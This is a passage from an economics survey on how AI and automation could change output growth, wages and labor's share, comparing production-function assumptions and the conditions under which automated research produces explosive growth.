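*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives a simpler rule, in which an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. Infinite software would then make people just 2 percent richer. The rule holds only when σ is close to 0.5. For a small share s, the gain is about s × σ/(1 − σ), which for software is 0.9 percent at a σ of 0.3 and 6 percent at 0.75. The 2 percent share is itself a figure for the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not the programmers at banks and carmakers.

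The formula also assumes that everyone stays at their old tasks. If the people who did the cognitive work all move to the remaining human tasks and double the labor there, output rises by 39 percent instead of 14 percent when σ is 0.25, and by 100 percent instead of 50 percent when σ is 0.5. Few lawyers could quickly become electricians, so the original figures may be closer to the truth at first, but they are too low as a long-run ceiling.

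In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI researchers' dramatic ones to weak links. Bayesian Investor replies to Jones that σ stops mattering once the tasks that hold production back no longer need people. The formula is consistent with both views. As s approaches 1, the gain grows without limit at any σ, so the two sides may disagree more about how many tasks AI will reach than about the production function.

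### Letting capital accumulate

Infinite productivity at a fixed set of tasks raises output once. Whether growth continues after that depends on what happens when people invest the extra output, which also varies with the production function.

As in Zeira's model, a Cobb-Douglas economy with a fixed workforce grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is capital's share of income. Better technology raises output, and part of the extra output becomes capital, which raises output again. If α is one third, these rounds add up to 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or 1.5 times g, so the economy grows by 1.5 percent a year when technology improves by 1 percent a year. If α is 95 percent, the multiple is 20, and the same improvement in technology produces growth of 20 percent a year.

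The larger multiplier takes a very long time to have its full effect. Consider an economy that invests 20 percent of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output and loses 5 percent of that capital each year to wear. Suppose α jumps to 95 percent without changing output on the first day. If technology still improves by 1 percent a year, annual output growth is about 4 percent in the first year, 6 percent after 30 years and 10 percent after 86 years. If people invested half of output instead, annual growth would start at about 15 percent. So for at least a generation, growth would depend more on investment than on the multiplier.

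When σ between capital and labor is below 1, investment cannot drive growth like this, and long-run growth depends on technology that acts like extra workers. Trammell and Korinek think this still describes today's economy. They cite a 2021 paper in which William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching growth explosion and found that growth was not accelerating and that information technology's share of capital was not rising sharply. They say updating the analysis to 2025 does not change these conclusions.

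When σ is above 1, capital can drive growth by itself if the economy builds machines faster than they wear out. Trammell and Korinek's clearest case is perfect substitution, as in the robot economy, where Y = AK + BL. Suppose this economy invests 20 percent of its output, 5 percent of its robots wear out each year, and A, the yearly output of one robot, grows by 3 percent a year. Once robots produce nearly everything, growth is 8 percent a year when A is 0.5. After 23 years, A has doubled and growth is 18 percent. After another 23 years, growth is 38 percent. The growth rate keeps rising because more productive robots also build new robots faster.

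This process might stop if saving fell, and automation can change saving because it shifts income between people who save different amounts. Trammell and Korinek cite Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna, who emphasized in 2018 that people who live mostly on wages save less than people who live mostly on capital. Saving would then rise as income moves to capital. Other economists have studied the opposite case, in which retirees own most of the capital and spend it quickly.

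Trammell and Korinek show that, under a standard theory of how people choose between spending now and later, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth if A keeps improving. The return on investment rises so quickly that people keep investing. The exception is if people's willingness to postpone spending falls fast enough as they grow richer. This result makes the acceleration more robust, but the theory still assumes that investors can always find something profitable to build.

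### Faster growth and the labor share

In a CES economy where only capital grows or improves, the wage is proportional to Y^(1/σ), so σ determines how the labor share changes as output grows. The table shows what happens when output rises a hundredfold and labor starts with 60 percent of income.

| σ between capital and labor | Wage, as a multiple of its old level | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60% |
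| 1.2 | 46 | 28% |
| 2 | 10 | 6% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 1.3 | 0.8% |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 0.6% |

The labor share falls at every σ above 1. If σ is only slightly above 1, workers keep a substantial share for a long time. We therefore can't conclude from the fall alone that most people will notice it within their lifetimes.

Trammell and Korinek find that faster growth and a falling labor share nearly always go together, and refer to Berg and his coauthors for the reasons. The exception is their economy with separate production functions for machines and consumer goods, where capital can grow without workers because machines alone produce machines, but producing consumer goods takes both machines and workers, combined in a Cobb-Douglas function.

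Suppose each machine can build half a machine a year, 40 percent of machines do this work, and 5 percent of all machines wear out each year. Capital then grows 15 percent a year. If capital's exponent in consumer goods is one third, consumption grows 5 percent a year and workers keep two thirds of the income from consumer goods. Labor's share of all income, including income from building machines, is about 55 percent and also stays constant.

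Trammell and Korinek are right to set this case aside when analyzing the very long run. If σ in consumer goods were above 1, labor's share would go to zero, and if it were below 1, consumption would stop growing unless technology made workers more productive.

The exact value of σ matters much less over a few decades. At 15 percent growth, capital takes a little over 30 years to increase a hundredfold. That increase would lower labor's share of consumer-goods income from 67 to 57 percent if σ were 1.1, and raise it to 77 percent if σ were 0.9. An economy that is only roughly Cobb-Douglas in consumer goods could therefore combine fast growth with a large labor share for decades. Trammell and Korinek point to a similar recent pattern, in which manufacturing has come to use more capital while demand for workers in services has stayed high.

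### Adding land

A common objection to rapid growth is that land, energy or materials would run short. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and that this share is not rising appreciably. People also use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface. Following a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, they assume a Cobb-Douglas relation between land (any fixed natural resource) and everything else, which keeps land's share of income constant.

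If machines can replace workers throughout such an economy, capital's share rises from about one third to 95 percent, so the growth multiplier rises from 1.5 to 20. Growth settles at a high rate instead of accelerating forever. The rate depends heavily on land's share of income. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 20 percent a year if land's share is 5 percent, 10 percent a year if land's share is 10 percent, and 5 percent a year if land's share is 20 percent. Labor's share still goes to zero, because machines replace workers in producing everything that land does not provide.

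If land and the other inputs are complements, output has a ceiling, which the infinite-automation formula gives. Suppose land receives 5 percent of income and every other input becomes infinitely abundant, so that s is 0.95. If σ between land and the other inputs is 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level. An economy growing 20 percent a year would get there in about 16 years, though in practice growth would slow long before then. The ceiling is only 2.7 times the starting level if σ is 0.25, and 8,000 times if σ is 0.75.

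A small income share is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because land that is cheap at the margin today could still limit production after everything else has multiplied. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that estimates of σ between energy and other inputs are often far below 1 over short periods, though they rise considerably over longer ones. They suggest that resources may have stayed cheap only because technology kept reducing the amount that production needs. If so, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which technology saves resources. They still expect a long period of accelerating growth before then if machines do both production and research.

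### Why wages may rise or fall

In an economy with constant returns to scale, competitive markets and only two inputs, labor and machines, adding machines cannot lower the wage. An extra machine raises total output by the return its owner receives. If it lowers the return on existing machines, the income their owners lose goes to workers, because no one else can receive it. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the return on machines doesn't fall, so the wage stays the same. Trammell and Korinek credit Nordhaus with noting that if machines are good but imperfect substitutes, wages rise rapidly along with output, as in the hundredfold table.

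They compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once the country has built enough equipment for everyone. If immigrants have different skills, existing workers gain as a group, but those in the jobs that immigrants do best may lose.

Wages can also fall when robots improve, because investors move capital away from the equipment that workers use. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where one sector uses only robots and the other uses workers and equipment. Suppose capital's exponent in the second sector is one third. If robots become twice as efficient, equipment must also earn twice as much to attract investment, so investors cut the equipment per worker by about 65 percent. The wage falls by 29 percent, although the economy can produce more than before. Wages stay level or rise only if the technology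 that makes workers more productive improves at least half as fast as robots do.

Fixed inputs can lower wages too. If an input has a Cobb-Douglas relation to the rest of production, Trammell and Korinek's equations imply that adding machines raises the wage only if

σ < 1/(the fixed input's share of income)

where σ is the elasticity between machines and the workers in question. More machines make workers more useful as long as the two are not perfect substitutes. But machines and workers also have to share the same fixed input, which lowers the value of both. Trammell and Korinek note that the input need not be land. It could be skilled labor, in which case the condition applies to the wages of unskilled workers.

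| Fixed input | Share of income | Adding machines raises the wage if σ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Land and natural resources | 5% | 20 |
| Ordinary equipment and buildings, for a few years | 33% | 3 |
| Skilled labor (illustrative share) | 40% | 2.5 |

Wages are therefore more likely to fall in the first years of rapid automation, before firms have built more of everything else. Someone who loses a job to AI may be unable to wait for firms to do this, or to learn the skills that have become scarce. If the complement is land instead, its share of income rises as the number of machines grows, and the limit on σ keeps falling until wages fall at any σ above 1.

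In the earlier task model, the wage rose and then fell as automation spread. Korinek and Donghyun Suh found the same pattern in 2024 when they fitted such a model to economic data and let machines take over every task by a certain date. Wages then stagnated at a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust but the later fall less certain, because one cannot tell from the data how productive people would be when competing directly with machines.

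Human workers may also stay in demand where customers want a person, such as in childcare, sports or religious services. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses and sailboats has gone up and down since engines replaced them, but has not approached zero. They conclude that economic theory cannot predict the price of such old-fashioned services.

### AI as a separate kind of capital

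In all these economies, AI is part of a single stock of capital or is a robot that competes with workers directly. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, separates AI from other capital with a *nested* CES function, in which one production function sits inside another:

Y = K^α [L^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

Here a is AI capital, φ is its productivity and K is all other capital. The inner function combines labor and AI with an elasticity of substitution σ, and the outer function combines the result with other capital. With L and K fixed, more AI capital lowers the labor share if σ is above 1, and it raises the wage if σ is below 1/α, or about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of output.

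In Yango's baseline, where σ is 2, a 10 percent increase in AI capital raises output by 1.4 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, and lowers the labor share by 1 percent. Yango divides the wage effect into a productivity effect of 1.38 percent and a displacement effect of −1.03 percent. These are responses to a small change, so they do not show what happens when AI takes over most work.

The same framework includes two functions that other economists use. If AI is a perfect substitute for labor, more AI capital lowers the wage while K is fixed. If AI only multiplies each worker's productivity, the wage always rises. An economist who chooses either function has therefore already assumed whether wages rise or fall.

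Yango considers a σ above 3 implausible because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor are below 1, but accepts that direct estimates for AI are scarce. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which uses a similar nested function, also states that the estimates it cites are for traditional capital. An AI system that can do a person's whole job could be a much closer substitute for labor than traditional capital such as a lathe.

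To test the outer Cobb-Douglas function, Yango replaces it with a CES function and finds that the wage then rises only if

σ < σₒ/s_K

where σₒ is the elasticity between other capital and the combination of labor and AI, and s_K is other capital's share of income. When σ is 2, σₒ has to be above about 0.67. Yango treats this as good news for the model's results, but the estimates quoted in the same paper suggest otherwise. A survey centers on 0.4 to 0.6, and a study based on individual factories gives 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates describe the relation between ordinary capital and labor, which is closer to σₒ than to σ. With σₒ at 0.5, the same 10 percent increase in AI capital would lower the wage by 0.33 percent instead of raising it by 0.35 percent. The labor share would still fall, by 1.7 percent instead of 1 percent.

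*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* keeps the outer Cobb-Douglas function so that traditional capital's share stays as stable as it has been historically. This is a sensible way to match past data, but it rules out the low values of σₒ that make wages fall.

A single elasticity for all three inputs is even more restrictive. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) makes this assumption for capital, labor and AI capital, and finds that the elasticity affects welfare more than any other parameter. But σₒ then equals σ, so the wage condition becomes s_K < 1, which is always true, and more AI capital raises the wage at any finite value of σ.

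Results about relative wages can depend less on the form of the production function. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) distinguishes workers whom AI can replace perfectly from workers who complement it. As long as firms use both AI and replaceable workers, the two must cost the same, so the wage gap depends only on the cost of making AI. Suppose replaceable workers account for half of that cost and the AI sector has a Cobb-Douglas function. Doubling the sector's productivity then quadruples the ratio of the complementary workers' wage to the replaceable workers' wage. Higher productivity also widens the gap if the AI sector has a CES function, and the function for final goods makes no difference. All these versions assume that AI replaces one group perfectly, so the result may not hold if it doesn't.

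### Stable, conditional and fragile results

The next table compares results across the main functions. A result is stable if it never reverses, conditional if it changes direction at a known point, and fragile if its size depends heavily on the function or its parameters. The parameter σ is the elasticity between tasks in the first row and between capital and labor in the others.

| Result | σ below 1 | σ = 1 | σ above 1 but finite | Perfect substitutes | Verdict |
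|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output if tasks earning a third of income become infinitely productive | 1.14 to 3.4 times as high, for σ from 0.25 to 0.75 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Fragile |
| Long-run growth from adding machines, with no better technology | None | None | Possible | Possible | Conditional |
| Long-run growth rate | Rate of labor-augmenting technology | Technology rate ÷ (1 − capital's share) | Depends on investment and machines' productivity | Depends on investment and machines' productivity | Fragile |
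| Labor share as machines multiply | Rises | Constant | Falls toward zero | Falls toward zero | Conditional |
| Wage as machines multiply, with no fixed input except labor | Rises | Rises | Rises | Unchanged | Stable |
| Wage as machines multiply, with Cobb-Douglas land | Rises | Rises | Rises if σ is below 1/(land's share) | Falls | Conditional |

The prediction that labor's share will fall does best on the four robustness questions. When σ is above 1, the share falls whether or not the model includes land or treats AI as a separate kind of capital. The main exception requires σ to be close to 1 in consumer goods. The models all unrealistically assume competitive markets, but companies that overcharged for AI or underpaid their workers would reduce labor's share even further.

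The prediction of faster growth has been tested on a less fair set of variants. Trammell and Korinek include land, as a critic would want, but mostly in the Cobb-Douglas form, which limits growth without stopping it. A critic would choose the complementary form, in which output has a ceiling unless technology saves resources. It is therefore safer to conclude that machines able to replace labor would speed up growth for a time than that growth would keep accelerating.

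The only result that holds in every column of the table is that adding machines never lowers the wage. But this result depends on every column assuming two inputs, one kind of worker and full employment. If the model also includes land, equipment that takes years to build or skills that take years to learn, adding machines can lower wages instead of raising them, even if σ stays the same.

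## Conditions that separate one growth regime from another

Many results about AI reverse when a parameter crosses a known threshold. The effect of more machines on labor's share of income, for example, changes sign when σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, crosses 1. A *regime condition* is an inequality, such as σ > 1, that determines what sort of long-run path an economy follows.

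Economists can sometimes be sure that sq exceeds δ without knowing any of the three numbers precisely. Suppose a fully automated economy grows at sq − δ, people invest a quarter of output (s = 0.25), and 5 percent of machines wear out each year (δ = 0.05). If q, the yearly output of a unit of capital, is 0.5, the economy grows 7.5 percent a year. Growth is 1.25 percent if q is half as large and 20 percent if it is twice as large, so in all three cases the economy grows without more workers. Economists can't be as sure when sq is close to δ. If the best estimate of q is 0.2, the two are equal, and even a tiny error in that estimate means the economy grows or shrinks instead of standing still.

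The conditions that matter most for transformative AI are how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation, whether some tasks are never automated, and the returns to automated research.

### When automation outruns capital

In the task model, capital and labor become interchangeable at the margin once K/b falls to L/(1 − b). The automated share b at which this happens rises as capital accumulates. It is 75 percent with three units of capital per worker, 90 percent with nine, and 99 percent with 99. Trammell and Korinek credit this result to Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). If the automated share stays above this rising threshold permanently, the economy grows like the one where robots build robots.

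Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, the economy invests 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its machines wear out each year. Each year, machines become able to do a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks, but they never improve at the tasks they already do. In the long run, the economy behaves roughly as follows.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Output growth | Labor share | Wage |
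|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Settles at 65% | Grows 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% | Settles at 25% | Grows 10% a year |
| 10% | 15% | Falls toward zero | Grows 10% a year |
| 20% | 15% | Falls toward zero | Stops rising |

Two boundaries separate the growth regimes. Above 7.5 percent a year, people cannot build machines fast enough to keep up with automation, and labor's share goes to zero. Aghion and colleagues mention this possibility and credit Pascual Restrepo with working it out. Workers are still better off than before, because their few remaining tasks are valuable. Above 15 percent a year, K/b also falls to L/(1 − b), and workers can earn only what a machine would cost.

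Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms have automated 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year in American private business and 4.2 percent in the computer industry. Both rates are well below these boundaries, though the boundaries would move if machines also improved at the tasks they already do. An economy could also cross the boundaries briefly. If AI learned a third of all tasks in two years, firms would need much longer than that to build the computers and robots to do them. Wages might then fall until firms had accumulated enough capital.

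The same condition can be met without any breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which a robot that can do any job already exists but costs too much. If capital's exponent is one third, firms start building these robots once the equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot that replaces one worker. Suppose the robot costs $10 million and each worker has $250,000 of equipment. If equipment per worker grows by 2 percent a year, firms will start building robots in about 150 years. If the robot also becomes 10 percent cheaper each year, they will start in about 24 years. So if full automation is possible at any finite cost, it comes eventually, because rising wages make the robots profitable, and it comes sooner the faster robots become cheaper.

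### Whether some task always needs a person

Jones and Tonetti distinguish three long-run possibilities by looking at the task that machines do worst.

With *full automation*, machines have at least some ability at every task. Wages rise until a machine is cheaper than a person even at the hardest task. After that, output is proportional to capital, and growth explodes because the machines keep improving.

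With *incomplete automation*, people always have to do some of the tasks, perhaps 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people might keep doing some tasks for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If machines became infinitely productive at the other 95 percent, output would be 3.6 times as high when σ is 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

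With *asymptotic automation*, machines can never do every task, but the share they cannot do shrinks toward zero. Growth may explode or settle at a steady rate, depending on how strongly new ideas speed up further automation.

An average measure of automation can't distinguish these cases. An economy where machines do 97 percent of tasks might be about to automate the last 3 percent or might never do so. Progress on the tasks machines do worst is better evidence of which will happen than progress on the tasks they already do well.

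Trammell and Korinek argue that full automation is possible because people have a finite set of physical and mental capabilities. Machines with all of them could do any task a person can, including tasks invented later. This is a good reply to the argument that people will always find new work. Trammell and Korinek also warn that anyone who extrapolates from the tasks listed in O*NET, an American database of occupations, may greatly underestimate how far away full automation is, because the list keeps growing.

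Their argument does not cover work that customers insist a person do. Such work holds back growth only if people also cannot replace it with something else. If nobody would accept a robot priest, but people were content with fewer religious services and more of everything else, output could keep growing. If people cannot do without human care for small children, the economy is closer to Jones and Tonetti's incomplete case.

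Full automation does not guarantee that growth will keep accelerating, either. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face physical limits on their efficiency. An economy without workers could still be limited by whichever essential machines are hardest to improve. It could grow by building more of them, but its growth rate would not rise much unless they got better.

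### Whether research speeds itself up

So far, the conditions have concerned the production of goods. AI could also do research, and better technology could then produce more AI researchers. To study this, economists use an *idea production function*, which relates the growth of technology to the effort that goes into research:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers, because some of them duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once technology has doubled.

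For technology to grow at a steady rate, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. Technology therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If research effort grows by 3 percent a year and λ/β is one third, technology grows by 1 percent a year. Economists can estimate λ/β by dividing the past growth rate of technology by the past growth rate of research effort.

When people do the research, R depends mainly on population. When machines do it, R depends on the stock of machines, which grows with output and hence with technology. Suppose technology doubles and the number of machines doing research doubles too. Effort then raises the rate of progress by a factor of 2^λ, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by a factor of 2^β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, progress slows by half. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, it speeds up by about a third. Automated research can therefore accelerate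 by itself if

λ/β > 1

Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates of λ/β. For the whole economy, Nicholas Bloom and coauthors estimated it at about 1/3 in 2020. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu raised this to about 3/5 in 2024 by correcting for the decline in researchers' average ability as more people went into research. This correction suits AI because a laboratory can run many copies of its best model. In semiconductors, efficiency has grown five times as fast as the research workforce, which implies a ratio of about 5. In AI software, a 2025 review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that the computing power needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than software efficiency, so the ratio is above 1.

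The estimates for single industries are probably too high for this purpose. Chip designers have benefited from better lasers, chemicals and software developed elsewhere, and counts of chip designers leave out the work behind those advances. AI researchers have also had far more computing power for experiments each year. If that accounts for much of their progress, the return to the researchers themselves is lower than the ratio suggests.

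With a ratio of 1/3, automating research alone would do little for long-run growth. If population grows by 1 percent a year, it would raise technology growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. It could still cause a large temporary burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips has been doubling about every ten months, a pace that would increase it 64-fold in five years. A burst of that size might produce machines that can automate everything else.

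### Capital in both production and research

The threshold of 1 applies when labor still limits the production of goods. If machines also do much of the work of production, the multiplier from reinvesting output strengthens the feedback. With a Cobb-Douglas production function, capital grows in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)), where α is capital's exponent. When α is one half, for instance, doubling A eventually quadruples the capital stock. If ξ is the exponent on capital in research, growth feeds on itself when

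ξ/(1 − α) > β

When research is fully automated, ξ equals λ, and the condition becomes λ/β > 1 − α. This condition is easier to satisfy when machines can do a larger share of production.

| Capital's exponent in production (α) | λ/β must exceed | With λ/β = 1/3 | With λ/β = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | Growth fades | Growth fades |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | Growth fades | Growth explodes |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | Growth explodes | Growth explodes |
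| 0.95 (only land not automated) | 0.05 | Growth explodes | Growth explodes |

"Fades" here means that growth slows if population is constant. In the bottom row, the estimates could be wrong by a factor of six without changing the result. In the top row, Ekerdt and Wu's estimate is so close to the threshold that an error of about a tenth would reverse the result. Economists can therefore be more confident about the effects of automating both production and research than about those of automating research alone.

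Korinek and Suh express the same idea as a threshold for automation. Once machines can do enough of the tasks in production and research, technology and output would reach infinity at a finite date. Aghion and colleagues call this a *Type II* growth explosion. In a *Type I* explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any date. Fully automated production leads to Type I if technology improves at a constant rate. Automated research can lead to Type II.

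Even a confident judgment about λ/β leaves the date of an explosion open, because the ratio determines whether growth accelerates, while the difference λ − β determines how fast. If technology starts out growing by 10 percent a year, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the formula gives infinite technology after 25 years. With the same starting growth but λ at 0.05 and β at 0.01, the ratio is still 5, but reaching that point takes 250 years. The historical data that economists use to estimate the ratio cannot show whether both numbers are high or both are low.

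### Several kinds of research at once

Software and chips improve each other's research, so studying either alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, and its research effort is the product of software efficiency and chip efficiency. Let λ be 0.3 and β be 0.5 in each field, a ratio of 0.6. If only software improves, each doubling multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.3 and divides it by 2^0.5, so progress slows. If both fields double together, research effort quadruples. The rate of progress in each field is then multiplied by 4^0.3 and divided by 2^0.5, so progress speeds up. The two ratios add up to 1.2, and in this example their sum must exceed 1 for progress to speed up.

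In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyze networks of research sectors like this one. They add an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. The result still holds with bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

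This weakens a common argument against explosive growth, that no single field has high enough returns. The six-year figure is much less secure than the condition, because it rests on the assumption that software research is already fully automated and depends on the separate values of λ and β in every field. The proviso about bottlenecks also brings back the race in the task model, since we still have to judge whether automation will spread fast enough.

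### When automated research does not speed growth

All of these calculations assume that enough research effort can always produce faster progress, which isn't true in some theories of growth. The number of researchers has risen enormously over the past century, while the growth rate in rich countries has stayed about the same. One explanation is that ideas have become much harder to find. Another is that extra researchers add almost nothing beyond a certain point, because experiments have to be done in sequence. In models of the second kind, the growth rate has a ceiling, which automation helps the economy reach sooner but doesn't raise. The estimates of λ/β can't rule this out, because the ratio could be the same even if λ and β were both close to zero.

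In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Philip Trammell takes the difficulty of doing research in parallel more seriously than most modelers do. He observes that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let more of them work at once, but somebody would have to develop it first. Trammell treats such tools as a separate input, *parallelization technology*, and assumes that progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means to divide it up.

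The outcome then depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep pace with research effort, the usual condition still applies. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate. A λ/β above 1 is therefore necessary for AI to improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of computers, but no longer sufficient. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share all their results. That would give progress a large one-time boost, but the tools would still have to keep improving afterward.

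Incentives can also limit growth. In models of *creative destruction*, a firm earns profits from an invention until a rival replaces it with a better one. Suppose an invention costs $10 million to develop and earns $2 million a year. Ignoring interest, the invention has to stay ahead for five years to pay for itself. If new inventions arrived every two years, firms would stop investing. Trammell and Korinek note that many of these models already treat capital as the only input to research and still don't predict explosive growth.

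Automation could reduce growth. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which an innovation has two stages, the first done by machines and the second by people. Faster machines shorten the time before a rival's innovation arrives, so human research becomes less profitable and firms do less of it. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, find a related effect on firms' choice of research. In their model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, and at first firms attempt more radical innovations. Beyond a certain level of automation, the threat of being replaced by a rival matters more, and firms may turn to small improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster because innovations are more frequent, but in some of their simulations it eventually grows more slowly.

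These effects are possible, but the limit in the example comes from the ratio of costs to profits. If AI reduced the cost of an invention to $2 million, a new one could arrive every year and still pay for itself. A publicly funded laboratory would not face the limit. Creative destruction is therefore a better reason to doubt infinite growth than to doubt faster growth.

### Futures that look alike

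A more serious objection is that people could know every condition and still not know which side of it their economy is on. Jones and Tonetti illustrate this best. They simulate an economy that automates both production and research, where ideas and automation each lead to more of the other. They run it with full, asymptotic and incomplete automation. In the incomplete case, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever.

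One set of simulations assumes that machines improve relative to people at the rate seen in American private business, 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth eventually explodes with full automation and falls back to a low rate with incomplete automation. With asymptotic automation, growth keeps rising while capital's share of income stays near 36 percent. Yet the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. In all of them, growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend.

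In the other set, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, so in this set the condition makes a visible difference within a few decades.

Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback between ideas and automation in a single number, Φ. With asymptotic automation, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth is nΦ/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. They calculate a Φ of 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. They also show that Φ is approximately

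(growth of workers' productivity at each task + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. They set workers' productivity growth at 0.5 percent and output growth at 3 percent. The table applies their formula to other values of x and σ.

| σ between tasks | x = 0.85% | x = 1.7% | x = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
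| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

The middle column uses the automation rate that ChatGPT estimated for private business. At that rate, the economy falls on opposite sides of the boundary when σ is 0.3 and when it is 0.5. If the true rate is half as high, growth does not explode at any of these values of σ, and if it is 4 percent, growth explodes at all of them. For private business, the condition's result is therefore only as reliable as the estimates of σ and the automation rate.

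Growth could still exceed normal rates if Φ were below 1. With a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, the formula gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year, though the economy would take a very long time to reach that rate. Over the lifetime of anyone alive today, how fast machines improve would matter more than whether Φ is slightly above or below 1.

### Deciding what to measure

The conditions are still useful because they show economists what to look for. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) used a growth model to work out what the data should show if an explosion were approaching. He had argued in a 2015 version that the key question was how easily information can replace other inputs. His six indicators include a σ above 1 between capital and labor, faster productivity growth, and increases in capital's share of income, the ratio of capital to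 output, and information technology's share of the capital stock. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

These tests are more informative together than separately. For example, monopoly power could raise capital's share of income but would not make productivity grow faster. For this reason, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows the indicators together and sets rules in advance for how strongly each one points to a takeoff. It treats them as signs that would be consistent with explosive growth, not as proof of it. In its July 1, 2026 update, the Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

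Nordhaus's tests could soon help distinguish Jones and Tonetti's two sets of simulations, since growth of more than 6 percent by 2030 would be easy to detect. The tests could not distinguish the three possible endings in the slower set, and they might not give much warning of an explosion that began in research. Trammell and Korinek point out that AI could speed up its own development for some time before anything unusual appeared in national statistics. The absence of a signal is therefore weak evidence against that scenario, but stronger evidence against the idea that robots and computers are already multiplying fast enough to drive growth by themselves.

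Measurements inside AI research could give earlier warning, but economists have barely begun to make them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two of the most important as future work, an estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when economic feedback is included and the return to research when economic growth is unsteady, as it would be during an explosion. Trammell suggests that researchers use existing systems to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period would let them separate the difficulty of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how many more agents could work usefully at once.

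## Whether measured parameters survive large-scale automation

The conditions for explosive growth depend on parameters such as the rate of automation, the returns to research and σ. Economists estimate these parameters from economies in which people still do much of the essential work. Even a precise estimate may not hold in an economy where machines do that work, because automation could change the parameter.

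In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the problem with a car. Someone could drive on a flat, dry road and measure exactly how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the accelerator. The result would be reliable until the road changed or part of the engine wore out, but the laws of friction and combustion would still hold afterwards. Haavelmo called a relationship *autonomous* to the extent that it still holds when other parts of the system change.

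Robert Lucas applied a similar idea to economic policy in 1976, now known as the *Lucas critique*. Suppose households have spent 90 cents of each extra dollar of income, mostly because past raises were permanent. A government that relies on this figure will overestimate how much of a one-time tax rebate they will spend, because people save more of a windfall. Lucas wanted economists to build models from people's preferences and the available technology, which should stay the same when policy changes. That remedy helps less with AI, because AI changes the technology.

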